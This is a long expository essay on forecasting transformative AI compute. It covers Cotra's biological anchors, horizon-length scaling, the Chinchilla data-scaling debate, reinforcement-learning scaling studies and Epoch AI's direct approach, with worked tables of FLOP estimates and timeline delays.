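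They also considered the compute used to run the game, which Cotra's formula leaves out. When the model uses much more compute than its environment, the best model size follows the same power law as before. An environment that uses as much compute as the model doubles the total. For a brain-sized model, a simulated world would have to use about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second to do this. The rich simulations Cotra imagines could use that much, but it is far more than any environment in these experiments used.

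Hilton and colleagues extrapolated their Dota 2 results to an infinitely large network and estimated how well it would play after 5 billion steps. They guess that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of play to become as good, which would make the person 100 to 1,000 times more efficient than the network at learning from experience. Cotra had raised her lifetime anchor by 3 orders of magnitude, partly because of such gaps. However, the programs in these experiments all started from scratch, and a program that had already learned useful things elsewhere should need less experience.

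### How the data requirement grows with the horizon

In Cotra's formula, training compute is proportional to the effective horizon, H. Hilton and colleagues used the MNIST task to test a narrower version of this assumption. Each reward in that task depends only on the latest guess, so an ideal learner would credit only that guess. They made the program credit earlier guesses too, with less credit for older ones, which added noise to the signal it learned from. The horizon h, which they varied from 1 to 256, set how far back the credit reached.

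They show that the variance of this signal is approximately:

A + B × (h + 1/h − 2)

A is the noise inherent in the task, and B determines how much noise comes from crediting the wrong guesses. The second term is zero when h is 1 and grows almost in proportion to h when h is large. A program can compensate for twice the variance by using twice as many examples at each step, so the number of examples it needs should be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h. In Hilton and colleagues' experiment, the number of steps needed to name 99% of the digits correctly did increase roughly linearly with h, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large models.

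The fixed part can make a big difference to an anchor. Suppose it equals the data that 1,000 steps of horizon would add. Lengthening the horizon from one step to 1,000 then only about doubles the data requirement, while Cotra's formula multiplies it by 1,000. Going from 1,000 steps to a million multiplies it by about 500, which is closer to the factor of 1,000 in her formula. Hilton and colleagues agree that the requirement eventually becomes proportional to the horizon, but they don't know whether the fixed part is ever negligible in realistic tasks.

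Cotra's effective horizon is also broader than the one tested in the MNIST experiment. It includes how rare and noisy rewards are, while the MNIST program got a reward at every step and never had to explore to find one. A founder who gets no useful feedback for a year has a harder problem than a program that learns immediately whether each guess was right and only spreads the credit over too many guesses.

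When a reader asked Hilton whether the results should raise or lower the long-horizon estimates, he answered that it depended on what the reader had expected. Someone who thought that data simply scales with the horizon should lower the estimate because of the fixed part, while someone who had ignored rare rewards might have to raise it. He also thought the results lent some support to the neural network anchors, because data requirements in reinforcement learning follow power laws and the multiplier varies widely. Putting more weight on those anchors could move the overall forecast either way, since they lie between the lifetime and evolution anchors.

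### Villalobos's review

In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, Pablo Villalobos of Epoch AI reviewed both parts of the hypothesis: that training compute equals the horizon length times a power of model size, and that this power is the same for every task. His conclusion, which he calls weak, is that the hypothesis cannot be used in practice to estimate the compute for transformative AI.

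He finds the theory on the exponent mildly encouraging. Besides the classical bounds from learning theory, he cites the perceptron, a single-layer network for which data must grow in proportion to parameters. Several other results for simple networks and training methods give errors that fall as the inverse square root of both model size and data. If errors can't fall faster than that, the two powers are equal and the data exponent is 1. Other theoretical analyses give different answers.

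The measurements Villalobos collected disagree widely, and one reader took his chart to support exponents anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.6. Villalobos thinks the measurements are too noisy to refute the hypothesis. He suspects that Henighan and colleagues missed the true optimum because Kaplan and colleagues had missed it for language, and he gives more weight to DeepMind's careful language result. In the discussion, he said he was more than 50% confident in an exponent of 1.

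The reader took Villalobos to mean that such a range leaves about 15 orders of magnitude of uncertainty in training compute, so forecasters should look for a better method. That figure treats the exponent as if it applied from the smallest models upwards. If a developer knows the data requirement at a trillion parameters, exponents of 0.3 and 1.6 give requirements 3.2 orders of magnitude apart at brain size. The gap grows to 11 if the developer knows the requirement only at a million parameters, roughly the scale of the game experiments. Reinforcement learning is in this second situation, so the argument for a better method is stronger for the long-horizon anchors than for language.

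Villalobos replied that his argument was about the coefficient, since even with an exponent of 1 someone has to estimate how much the horizon multiplies the data. One way is to fit a scaling law to the task itself, but this works only for existing training methods. He said it also takes a lot of compute and careful tuning, and that OpenAI's researchers had got it wrong for language. He doubted that more than a handful of organisations could do it.

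The other way is to reason about the task, and he thinks doing this naively gives estimates that are too high. Running a company seems to involve feedback that takes months or years, but someone learning to do it probably gets most of the useful feedback much sooner. Nobody knows how to break such a job into shorter tasks and work out how much each one matters. Developers can also train on easier versions first, or transfer skills from other tasks, and so need less training on the long task.

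As a possible fix, he suggested dividing training into phases and giving each its own horizon. A language model would have a horizon of one token while it learns to predict text and a longer one while it learns from human ratings of its answers. He had not tested the idea. In the meantime, he would keep Cotra's broad distribution over horizons and lean towards the short end, because researchers have repeatedly turned long-horizon tasks into short-horizon learning problems.

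### Reinforcement learning studies since 2025

The conjecture that careful measurement would bring the exponent to 1 got a better test in October 2026. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a Google DeepMind study, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) applied Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget method to StarPilot and to Craftax, a game about fighting and exploring through a series of levels. They first worked out how the best batch size and learning rate change with compute, then trained networks of many sizes at six budgets from 1e15 to 1e18 FLOP, with ten runs of each. They compared every pair of programs on the same 1,024 levels and computed Elo ratings, as in chess. The ratings rose much more smoothly with compute than the raw scores did.

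The best model size, measured in FLOP per frame of the game, grew as compute^0.44 in StarPilot and compute^0.43 in Craftax. The number of frames therefore grows as model size to the power 1.27 in StarPilot and 1.33 in Craftax. Laws fitted on budgets up to 1e17 FLOP predicted the best size at 1e18 to within 31% for StarPilot and 3% for Craftax. Zheng and colleagues then used the Craftax law to plan a run of 1e19 FLOP, which scored 54.0% on the game's benchmark, against 20.6% for the best earlier published result. The run used 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the earlier program.

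For StarPilot, Hilton and colleagues' results had implied data exponents of 0.53 and 0.85. The later value is higher, just as better methods had raised the language exponent, but the two teams also used different learning algorithms. An exponent near 1.3 is slightly awkward for the forecasts, because Cotra's original distribution for α and Finnveden's revised one both give a probability of about 1% or less to values that high. The game results suggest that Finnveden's distribution is too narrow for tasks other than text. If 1.3 were right for the brain-sized model, extrapolating from a known requirement at a trillion parameters would give a data requirement about 0.7 orders of magnitude larger than with an exponent of 1.

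Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law covers every task. In Craftax, a larger network beat a smaller one at 1e14 FLOP, lost to it at 3e14 and beat it again at 1e15. They attribute the reversal to the game's rules. Agents first learn to fight for points, then discover that entering the dungeon earns more points and stop fighting, which the first level doesn't require. While they were replacing one skill with another, the smaller network did better because it could train on more frames with the same compute. A language model, by contrast, keeps needing more capacity because it has to fit an ever larger body of text. Their study covers only one algorithm, and they expect that others might scale differently.

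A second group of studies concerns value-based methods, in which a program learns to estimate the future reward from each possible action. These programs store their experience and can train on it repeatedly, so they can use extra compute to learn more from the same data. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on simulated robots and control tasks in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*. As the program made more updates per step of experience, the experience needed to reach a given score fell towards a minimum, following a power law. They kept the model size fixed, so their law cannot give a data exponent.

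Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, added model size. In their formula, U is the number of updates per step of experience and the remaining letters are constants that depend on the task and the target score:

Data for a given score = minimum + (a / U)^p + (b / P)^q

Fu and colleagues hold the score fixed, and under this law larger models need less data to reach it. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has the same property, which is why a model half the size of Chinchilla needs more text to match it. Cotra's assumption that larger models need more data doesn't conflict with this, because the data exponent in that formula describes how data should grow when the developer also wants the larger model to perform better.

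Fu and colleagues come closer to that with a second set of fits, in which the best model size and the best amount of data are each a power of the total budget. Combining the two would give a data exponent, but the fitted powers for model size differ from task to task, and they would probably also change with how heavily the budget weights data. In many cases, quite different combinations of model size and updates worked about equally well. The experiments used small networks on simulated robots, and Fu and colleagues leave language and vision to later work.

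Reinforcement learning on language models is closer to what developers now do, but it has produced a different kind of law. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a curve to the share of problems a model solves, which rises with compute and then levels off. Researchers can use the early part of a run to predict the rest, and can avoid methods that do well with little compute but fall behind with more. The curve depends on compute alone, so it gives no rule for how the amount of training should change with model size.

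*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compares language models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters as they learn to solve mathematics problems. Larger models did better than smaller ones at the same compute budget, and a law fitted on models of up to 32 billion parameters could be extended to the 72-billion model. But if the largest model does best at every budget, the experiment has not found the point at which a larger model would get too little data, and the data exponent can't be estimated without it. The models had also already been trained on text, and larger models have usually had more of that training. A forecaster who splits training into phases, as Villalobos suggests, would have a well-tested law for learning from text but would still have to guess how much reinforcement learning a brain-sized model needs afterwards.

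## Whether the new law lengthens or shortens the forecast

The compute-optimal law raises the estimated compute needed to train a brain-sized model by 1 to 2.6 orders of magnitude. But developers who follow it can also train a better language model with the compute they already have, which ought to bring transformative AI closer. Forecasters began arguing about this soon after DeepMind published the result. They mostly disagreed about whether a forecast should hold a model's size or its performance fixed.

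### The dispute of 2022

The argument began in the comments on nostalgebraist's Alignment Forum post. Jacob Hilton wrote that the new exponent moves the forecast for transformative AI a few years later, to the extent that a forecaster trusts the neural network anchors. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the result should shorten timelines overall, because researchers now knew how to reach any given level of performance with less compute than earlier projections had implied.

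nostalgebraist thought that both were right, but about different things. The actual arrival of transformative AI should move closer, unless developers run short of text. The date that Cotra's method produces should move further away, because her parameter count stays fixed however good cheaper models become in the meantime.

nostalgebraist added that other efficiency improvements would lengthen the forecast in the same way. Suppose engineers find a design that performs half as many operations per parameter. A model with the brain's computing speed then has twice as many parameters, so under the new law it needs twice as much data and twice as much training compute. An improvement that any developer would welcome doubles the estimate, unless the forecaster also credits it as algorithmic progress.

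Cotra agreed with Hilton about her own method. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she wrote that her brain-sized model would need more data than she had thought. She counted this as a reason for a later date, but considered her reasons for an earlier one much stronger. The best defence of her position is that experiments on language models are evidence about how much data a network of a given size needs, not about the size of the brain.

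Kokotajlo responded by lowering the estimate of model size. If a network with fewer parameters and more data performs as well as the brain-sized one in the original forecast would have, then the forecast should use the smaller network. nostalgebraist doubted that the new law would change the forecast much in either direction, because Cotra's distribution for the exponent already included the new value.

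Hilton did not dispute that better scaling speeds up real progress. He said the size of the effect depends on whether the discovery amounts to several years of progress beyond what a forecaster had expected, and he didn't think it was nearly that large. The refitted loss formula that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024 allows a rough check. With the best split between parameters and tokens, a developer could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60% of its compute, and Gopher's with about half.

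Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every 2.5 years. At that rate, the two savings equal 1.8 and 2.5 years of progress, and DeepMind's paper came out about 1.7 years after the date on her draft. Other improvements arrived in the same period, so progress exceeded her forecast by more than this comparison suggests. The comparison still supports Hilton's view that the discovery was a modest surprise for models of that size.

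### Holding size fixed or holding loss fixed

The compute saving is larger for a brain-sized model, because the old rules would have left it further from the best split between parameters and tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues' formula gives the loss a model with 3e14 parameters would have reached on the old amount of data, and the combination of parameters and tokens that reaches the same loss with the least compute. The table compares the two ways of using the new law for each of the three old values of the data coefficient, K.

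| Old K | Compute if size stays at 3e14 parameters | Model size that matches the old loss | Compute if loss stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Up 2.6 OOM | 5e12 | Down 1.1 OOM |
| 250 | Up 1.8 OOM | 2.5e13 | Down 0.5 OOM |
| 1,700 | Up 1.0 OOM | 1.1e14 | Down 0.1 OOM |

The last column can only show a fall, since the best split never needs more compute than another split that reaches the same loss. The sizes of the falls are much less certain, because they come from a formula for text, extended to models more than four orders of magnitude larger than the ones it was fitted to. The rise at fixed size is always larger than the fall at fixed loss, and the two grow together because both depend on how undertrained the old rule would have left the model.

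The larger run also produces a better model. With a K of 250, the brain-sized model trained under the new law has about 60% less avoidable loss (loss above the minimum any model can reach) than it would have under the old rule.

One reply to Cotra's update argued that finding a better scaling law can only bring the forecast forward, because developers could still use the old one. Another commenter answered that the effect depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. If the forecaster assumes the brain was trained roughly optimally, learning that optimal training takes more data pushes the date back. If the forecaster has a particular loss in mind, a more efficient law brings the date forward. The first commenter accepted this logic but questioned the assumption that the brain was trained optimally, since biology tightly limits both brain size and experience. In that commenter's view, the later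 date makes sense only to someone who relies mainly on the anchors and gives little weight to the current pace of AI progress.

The objection is right that developers lost no options when DeepMind published its results. A forecaster's estimate can still rise, though. If Cotra underestimated how much data a brain-sized network needs, correcting that can raise the estimate even though training has only become easier. But anyone who would have been satisfied with the old network trained on the old amount of data has no reason to train on more.

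The new law could also lengthen a forecast based purely on performance, because the two studies differ in their loss formulas as well as their recommended splits. Cleo Nardo compared the formulas over a wide range of model sizes and datasets in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (2022), a short report written as a work trial for Epoch AI. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts a higher loss than Kaplan and colleagues' for most combinations, including all the very large ones. At 3e14 parameters, for example, the Kaplan law for plentiful data gives a loss of about 0.9, well below the 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated as the lowest possible loss.

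Those two numbers come from different text and tokenizers, so the comparison is loose. Nardo adds that the Kaplan formula has to fail at this scale because it sets no minimum loss, and therefore draws no conclusion about timelines from the gap. nostalgebraist made the related observation that the gains from extra compute shrink at large scales in DeepMind's own projections. Forecasters who had extrapolated the Kaplan loss curve to brain size and taken the result literally should have become more pessimistic in 2022, while those who had looked only at how well existing models performed had reason to become more optimistic.

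Holding loss fixed is also problematic because nobody knows what loss a transformative model must reach. Epoch AI's later direct approach, which *Now this is forecasting* contrasts with Cotra's, extrapolates the loss itself.

To get the saving at fixed loss, the developer also has to train the smaller model on more text. With a K of 250, the old brain-sized model used 95 trillion tokens, and the smaller model that matches its loss needs about 350 trillion, slightly more than the 300 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimate as the stock of public text. nostalgebraist's exception for data shortages therefore matters most for models near this size.

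Nardo pointed out that once developers have used all the text, any extra compute has to go into more parameters. A law that puts more compute into data could therefore speed up the growth of model size by exhausting the text sooner. Assuming a cap of 3.2 trillion tokens, Nardo expected developers to run out in December 2023 under the new law, instead of May 2025 under the old one. The cap was much too low, since Moonshot AI reports training Kimi K2 on nearly five times as many tokens, but the reasoning would apply to a higher cap too. Once the text runs out, a developer might build a brain-sized model earlier than is optimal under the new law, and the model would be undertrained.

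### Correcting a constant or crediting progress

Because Cotra accounts for algorithmic progress separately, whether the new law lengthens or shortens the forecast also depends on what her 2020 estimate should include. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a summary for general readers, describes that estimate as the training computation a brain-sized network would take "right now". The data requirement could therefore be the amount of data that networks actually needed in 2020, or the amount that researchers would have given them then.

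If the forecast's compute requirement means what the networks needed, DeepMind's finding is a correction. Hoffmann and colleagues trained ordinary transformers and introduced no new architecture. A developer in 2020 could have divided the same compute between parameters and data in the same way and trained an equally good model. The best division had not changed since then, but Kaplan and colleagues had mismeasured it.

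If the baseline is what researchers would have done, the compute-optimal training result counts as progress. Cotra based her progress term mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which Astral Codex Ten quotes her discussing. They retrained six image classifiers, published between 2012 and 2019, until each matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 16 months. By that measure, learning to divide compute better between model size and training data is progress, because it reduces the compute needed to match an earlier model.

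Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured. She argued that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody had yet trained a transformative model, so improvements to it would have to come indirectly from work on other tasks. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model.

Training practice before 2022 gives the progress reading some support. Nardo analysed 45 language models published between January 2018 and August 2022. Their parameter counts grew about threefold a year and their training tokens about 2.3-fold, so tokens grew roughly as parameters^0.74. This growth fell between the Kaplan rule for compute-optimal training and the new one. Extending Nardo's trend lines to 3e14 parameters gives about 1.6e14 tokens, or one for every two parameters. Cotra's published median implies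 about one for every three. Her estimate was thus close to what developers would have used to train a model that size if the trends had continued.

Reading the finding as a correction still fits Cotra's formula better, because she took her data requirement from measurements and theory, not from a survey of what companies did. She also treated it as a correction in 2022. A forecaster who starts from a level of performance would more naturally read it as progress.

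Either reading can support a consistent forecast, but combining them counts the finding twice. For example, the medium-horizon anchor has a median of 3e34 FLOP, and the refitted formula gives a saving of about 3.3 for a K of 250.

| Treatment | Requirement with 2020 algorithms | Saving credited to the new split | Result in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 2e36 | None | 2e36 |
| Progress | 3e34 | Factor of 3.3 | 1e34 |
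| Both at once | 2e36 | Factor of 3.3 | 6e35 |

The third row is wrong because a run of 2e36 FLOP already uses the recommended split between parameters and data, so it cannot save compute by moving it from parameters to data. A forecaster who raises the anchor should therefore measure later progress from a compute-optimal baseline.

A forecaster can easily count the saving from the better split twice without noticing. Suppose someone raises the 2020 requirement and then applies a measured rate of algorithmic progress. If that rate came from comparing models from before 2022 with later ones, part of the improvement may come from the better split, in which case the forecaster has deducted a saving that the raised requirement already includes. The same error can occur when the requirement is lowered. Anyone who follows Kokotajlo and cuts the parameter count until the loss matches the old model's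 has already taken the saving, and crediting it again as progress makes the forecast too early.

### Whether the brain is undertrained

Kokotajlo's smaller parameter count needs a justification, since Cotra took the larger one from the brain. A commenter on Cotra's update offered one, crediting an earlier remark by Rohin Shah, who writes a newsletter on AI alignment research. The compute-optimal law balances parameters against tokens, assuming compute is the only constraint. For an animal, though, doubling the data means doubling its lifespan or the speed of its neurons. A longer childhood gives it more chances to die before it reproduces, while a larger brain mainly uses more energy. Evolution may therefore have settled on more synapses and less experience than a developer would choose, in which case a much smaller network with far more data might match a person.

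The brain is short of data by the compute-optimal rule. Someone who read three tokens a second without a break for a billion seconds (32 years) would read 3 billion tokens. Spread over 3e14 parameters, that is one token for every 100,000 parameters, while the rule recommends 21 tokens per parameter.

According to Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a network of 3e14 parameters trained on 3 billion tokens does no better than one with 900 million parameters trained on 21 billion. GPT-2, released in 2019, had more parameters than the smaller network. If the brain followed the same law as a transformer, models from a few years ago would already have matched people at nearly everything, which they did not.

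People learn from more than words, which makes the comparison less extreme. Another commenter put a person's sensory input at about a million bits a second, or 1e15 bits over a billion seconds. At a guessed 20 bits per token, that comes to 5e13 tokens, or one for every six parameters. The brain would still be undertrained by a factor of more than 100, and the matching network would have about 15 trillion parameters and 200 trillion tokens. The size of the smaller model therefore varies by a factor of more than 10,000 depending on how one counts a person's experience. The same commenter thought that low-level visual data was highly redundant, which would put the better figure between the two estimates.

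The main counterargument is that biological learning follows different laws. Training Chinchilla took about 6e23 FLOP, close to the 1e24 that Cotra assigns to a human lifetime. If the transformer law applied to brains, the brain would be badly undertrained, and a compute-optimal model that used about the same compute should outperform it. Yet Chinchilla could not do most of what an adult does. The brain therefore seems to get more out of its data than a transformer does, and a law fitted to transformers can't establish how far evolution was from the best split between network size and training data for brains.

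Commenters on Cotra's update offered several explanations for the difference. People choose what to learn next, while Hoffmann and colleagues' models read text in no particular order. Children also follow a kind of curriculum, with years of looking, touching and moving before they deal with much abstract language. Someone also suggested treating evolution as the brain's pre-training. This would reverse the argument, because the data and compute behind a brain would then be enormous and its size would be the scarce resource. The reply was that a genome is tiny beside the brain's synapses and can't carry much of what a person knows. Cotra's figures of 7.5e8 bytes for the genome and at least 1e14 synapses for the brain are consistent with this.

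A separate objection is that a smaller model might match a person's present abilities but learn new things more slowly. The commenter argued that a larger network improves more from the same new data, and that fast learning is much of what makes people intelligent. This matters for Cotra's forecast because in 2020 she expected a transformative model to need something like human efficiency at learning. By 2022 she thought the first such models could probably do without it, since a system that automated most of AI research and engineering might be enough. Her later view weakens the case for requiring a network the size of a brain.

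The gap in data efficiency between brains and language models can also be read as a reason for longer or shorter timelines, and Nardo thought it shortened them. Language models use their parameters about as well as brains do, so Nardo argued that they have little room to improve if performance depends mainly on parameters, but a lot of room if data matters as much. Nardo compared this to a friend who has run half a marathon in 90 minutes. If you learn that her shoelaces were untied the whole way, you should expect her to finish sooner than you had thought, because she will probably tie them.

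Two readers of the essay raised good objections. One pointed out that, unlike tying a shoelace, making a language model learn from as little text as a child does was something nobody knew how to do, and research on such problems can stall for years. The other said that finding one large improvement is evidence that more are available but also leaves one fewer to find. Another reader, jacob_cannell, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Nardo's. He argued that because people do better at language with orders of magnitude less data, the transformer recipe of the time would never scale to human-level AI, and that the 2022 result mainly showed how little any one scaling law could be trusted.

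Because training compute now grows as the square of the parameter count, a smaller size estimate could cancel the rise in compute. A rise of 2.5 OOM disappears if the model shrinks by 1.25 OOM, a factor of about 18, to 17 trillion parameters, which is close to the sensory estimate of 15 trillion. A rise of 1 OOM disappears if the model is about a third of its original size.

A change of that size is small compared with the uncertainty in the brain estimate. Cotra had already adjusted by one order of magnitude for the differences between natural and human designs, and allowing for undertraining is a second adjustment of the same kind. The argument is a fair reason to shift the size distribution down somewhat, but it doesn't determine how far, so a forecaster who picks a shift that exactly cancels the rise is picking it for convenience.

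### From orders of magnitude to years

A rise in the compute requirement delays the forecast by the time that growth in affordable compute takes to make up the difference. The relevant quantity is effective compute, the compute that a company can afford multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the delay is:

Years = OOM / log(g)

Astral Codex Ten puts the yearly growth in the early forecasts, Cotra's and a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson, at 3.6-fold. From Epoch AI's data on what actually happened, it gives 10.7-fold, made up of 3.6-fold growth in compute and 3.0-fold growth from algorithms. (The two 3.6s are unrelated, since the one for the early forecasts already includes algorithms.)

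| Rise in the requirement | Delay at 3.6× a year | Delay at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 OOM | 1.8 years | 1.0 years |
| 1.8 OOM | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 2.5 OOM | 4.5 years | 2.4 years |

Hilton's "few years" for a tenfold rise is a little longer than the first row gives. The same formula converts the savings at fixed loss into time. With a K of 250, the saving of 0.5 OOM brings the date forward by about 11 months at the slower rate and six months at the faster one.

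These conversions assume steady growth, which Cotra did not expect. She thought spending on training runs could rise quickly for a while because it started from a low level. But if transformative AI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, she thought companies would be spending tens of billions of dollars on a run and would struggle to keep spending more. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would increase only through cheaper hardware and better algorithms. She assumed each would double it about every 2.5 years, for combined growth of about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, 2.5 OOM takes more than ten years to make up and 1 OOM takes about four, so the same gap in compute can cause a longer delay late in the forecast than early in it.

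The conversion also assumes that every anchor shifts by the same amount, but the lifetime and evolution anchors don't move. If the neural network anchors rise by 2.5 OOM and the genome anchor by 1.5, the average rise under Cotra's weights is about 1.8 OOM, or 3.2 years at the slower rate. The effect on early dates is smaller still, because much of the probability that Cotra gave to the 2020s and early 2030s comes from the low-compute end of the distribution, where the lifetime anchor matters most.

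If the 3.0-fold yearly gain from algorithms includes any of the saving from dividing compute better between model size and data, the shorter delays in the last column count that saving twice, once in the corrected requirement and once in the faster rate of progress. The formula also leaves out any shortage of data, which would delay a brain-sized language model even if a company could pay for the compute.

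Cotra made other revisions at least as large in her 2022 update. She concluded that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated, and that correction alone cancels a rise of 1 OOM. She also lowered her standard for what counts as transformative, gave more weight to short horizons, and moved her median date for transformative AI to 2040, about ten years earlier than in her report.

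The rate of algorithmic progress mattered more than any of these. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error in Cotra's dates to it, because she assumed growth of about 30% a year and Epoch AI's data show 200%. The difference is about 0.36 OOM a year, so in seven years it offsets the 2.5 OOM that the new scaling law added.

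## Later forecasts built on the compute-optimal law

The compute-optimal law predicts only loss, so forecasters who preferred to hold performance fixed had to convert loss into a more meaningful measure of performance. Lukas Finnveden used scores on standard tests. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI used the length of text a model can write before a reader notices that it wasn't written by a person. With both methods, the new law gives an earlier forecast. Other forecasters kept Cotra's way of estimating training compute, which relies on the 2020 data rule.

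### Test scores plotted against loss

Finnveden began in 2020 with the GPT-3 family, models of different sizes that OpenAI had trained on the same text. He plotted each model's score on each benchmark against its loss on text held back from training. He rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as 0% and his guess at the best possible score as 100%. He then fitted an S-shaped curve to each group of benchmarks, extended it to losses that no model had reached, and used the Kaplan laws to estimate how much compute those losses would take.

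Finnveden also needed a scaling law to place any model whose developer had not published a comparable loss. Google had not published one for PaLM, so *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* estimated the model's position from its parameter count and number of training tokens. PaLM's average score fell on the curve he had fitted to the GPT-3 models alone. PaLM was above trend on SuperGLUE, a collection of reading and reasoning tests, and below trend on question answering. Finnveden did not rely much on the average because he had weighted the benchmarks arbitrarily. He also thought two years of better algorithms should have lifted PaLM above the curve.

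In 2023 Finnveden redrew the graph with the compute-optimal law. The horizontal axis now showed how far a model's loss was above the formula's floor and how much compute an optimal run would need to reach that loss. This moved PaLM back by about half an order of magnitude of compute. PaLM had trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter, and by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a run with the best split between parameters and tokens could match its loss with about 7e23 FLOP instead of the 2.5e24 that Google used. Every extrapolated score therefore took less compute to reach, even before Finnveden added new models.

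The size of the shift depends on constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With their refitted formula, matching PaLM takes about 1.5e24 FLOP, so PaLM moves back by only a quarter of an order of magnitude.

Losses were also hard to compare between papers. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has a floor of 1.69, but Finnveden had seen estimates of about 0.7 for ideal text prediction. Much of that gap comes from units, because the 1.69 is in nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm) per token, while the 0.7 is in bits per character. At about four characters per token, 1.69 nats per token is about 0.6 bits per character. The two studies also used different text and tokenizers, which converting units can't correct for, so Finnveden could not simply apply his benchmark curves to the new law.

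In 2023, Finnveden converted each GPT-3 model's reported loss into the smallest model and dataset that could reach it under the Kaplan laws, then put those numbers into Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Using the real parameter and token counts would have been simpler, but it would probably have overstated the small models' performance. All the models had trained on 300 billion tokens, and he suspected that poor training settings had kept the small ones from making full use of that much text. The two methods agree at about 3e21 FLOP but differ by a factor of four for the smallest models and 1.6 for GPT-3, so the axis has an error of a few tenths of an OOM before any extrapolation.

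In 2022, a reader tried a quicker method, overlaying the two studies' published curves. The result suggested that 1e25 FLOP would now achieve what had required 1e27 under the Kaplan laws. Finnveden rejected the comparison because it assumed that developers would have followed the 0.37 data exponent indefinitely, whereas his own extrapolations already used a higher one, and because it treated the two papers' losses as the same quantity.

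Two newer models then provided a modest test of the redrawn graph. For PaLM 2, Google's 2023 successor to PaLM, Finnveden relied on a press leak that gave 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens. The average trend was consistent with his estimates of the model's compute. GPT-4 had published scores on only four of his more than 20 benchmarks. It scored above the trend on one, matched it on one and fell below it on two, and its average was on the trend. According to an estimate in a reply in the discussion, a 90% average would take about one order of magnitude more compute, and 95% about three. By then these benchmarks were nearly solved, so the curves could not show how much compute a transformative model would need.

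### From loss to a convincing text

Barnett wanted a threshold that did not depend on any particular benchmark. In 2021 he had proposed extrapolating loss until it reached the estimated unpredictability of human text, which he took to be roughly human level. Under the compute-optimal law, loss approaches this floor but never reaches it. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023), he instead asked how close to the floor loss needs to get. The technical report is *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), and Epoch AI calls the method the direct approach.

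A model's loss is the sum of the unpredictability of the text itself and the extra loss from the model's errors, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence is also the average amount of evidence that each token of human text gives an ideal judge against the idea that the model wrote it. If E, the minimum loss in Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, equals the unpredictability of text, then the loss above E measures how quickly an ideal judge can tell the model from a person.

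Suppose the judge starts with even odds and reads until 90% sure. Odds of nine to one correspond to ln 9, or 2.2 nats of evidence. The judge will reach the wrong conclusion a tenth of the time, so the average evidence at the stopping point is 0.8 × 2.2, or 1.76 nats. In general, with c for the required confidence:

Tokens needed = slowdown × (2c − 1) × ln(c / (1 − c)) / (loss − E)

The slowdown accounts for human judges noticing only part of the evidence. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.23 above the lowest achievable loss, so an ideal judge would need about eight tokens to identify its writing. A person 50 times slower would need about 400 tokens.

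Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the number of tokens a judge needs to tell the model from an expert. In their chess example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, and nearly all games end sooner, the program must play at about grandmaster level. Their central assumption is that a model nobody can tell from an expert is at least as competent as the expert. A model may also be that competent without resembling an expert, as when a program plays Go brilliantly but nothing like a person. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the compute needed.

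Barnett and Besiroglu use scientific research as their example of a transformative task and represent it by the writing of papers. In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, a tool published later in 2023, an average paper is about 5,600 tokens long. The required k-performance and the slowdown both come from a poll of Epoch AI staff. In the technical report, k-performance has a median of about 21,000 tokens, with the middle 70% of the distribution between about 3,100 and 142,000. The slowdown has a median of 53 and runs from about 10 to 290.

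Given those two numbers, the compute-optimal law gives the compute required. Loss above the floor falls roughly in proportion to compute^−0.155, so the number of tokens a judge needs rises as compute^0.155. This relationship is a straight line only on logarithmic axes, although the technical report calls it linear. Training a model to sustain a text ten times longer takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute. The figures below apply the formula at 90% confidence.

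| Text the model must sustain | Judge's slowdown | FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues' constants | FLOP, Besiroglu and colleagues' constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 tokens | 53 | 1e31 | 2e29 |
| 21,000 tokens | 290 | 1e30 | 2e28 |
| 21,000 tokens | 53 | 6e34 | 3e32 |
| 21,000 tokens | 10 | 3e39 | 3e36 |

Barnett's central range was 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he considered 1e40 a reasonable hard upper bound. One commenter put the method's uncertainty at less than 10 orders of magnitude (OOM), against more than 20 for Cotra's, but this compares Barnett's personal range with Cotra's whole distribution. If the poll distributions for k-performance and the slowdown are independent, they alone give an 80% interval about 18 OOM wide. The direct approach has fewer inputs than the biological anchors forecast, but its output is nearly as uncertain.

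### How the direct approach compares with the anchors

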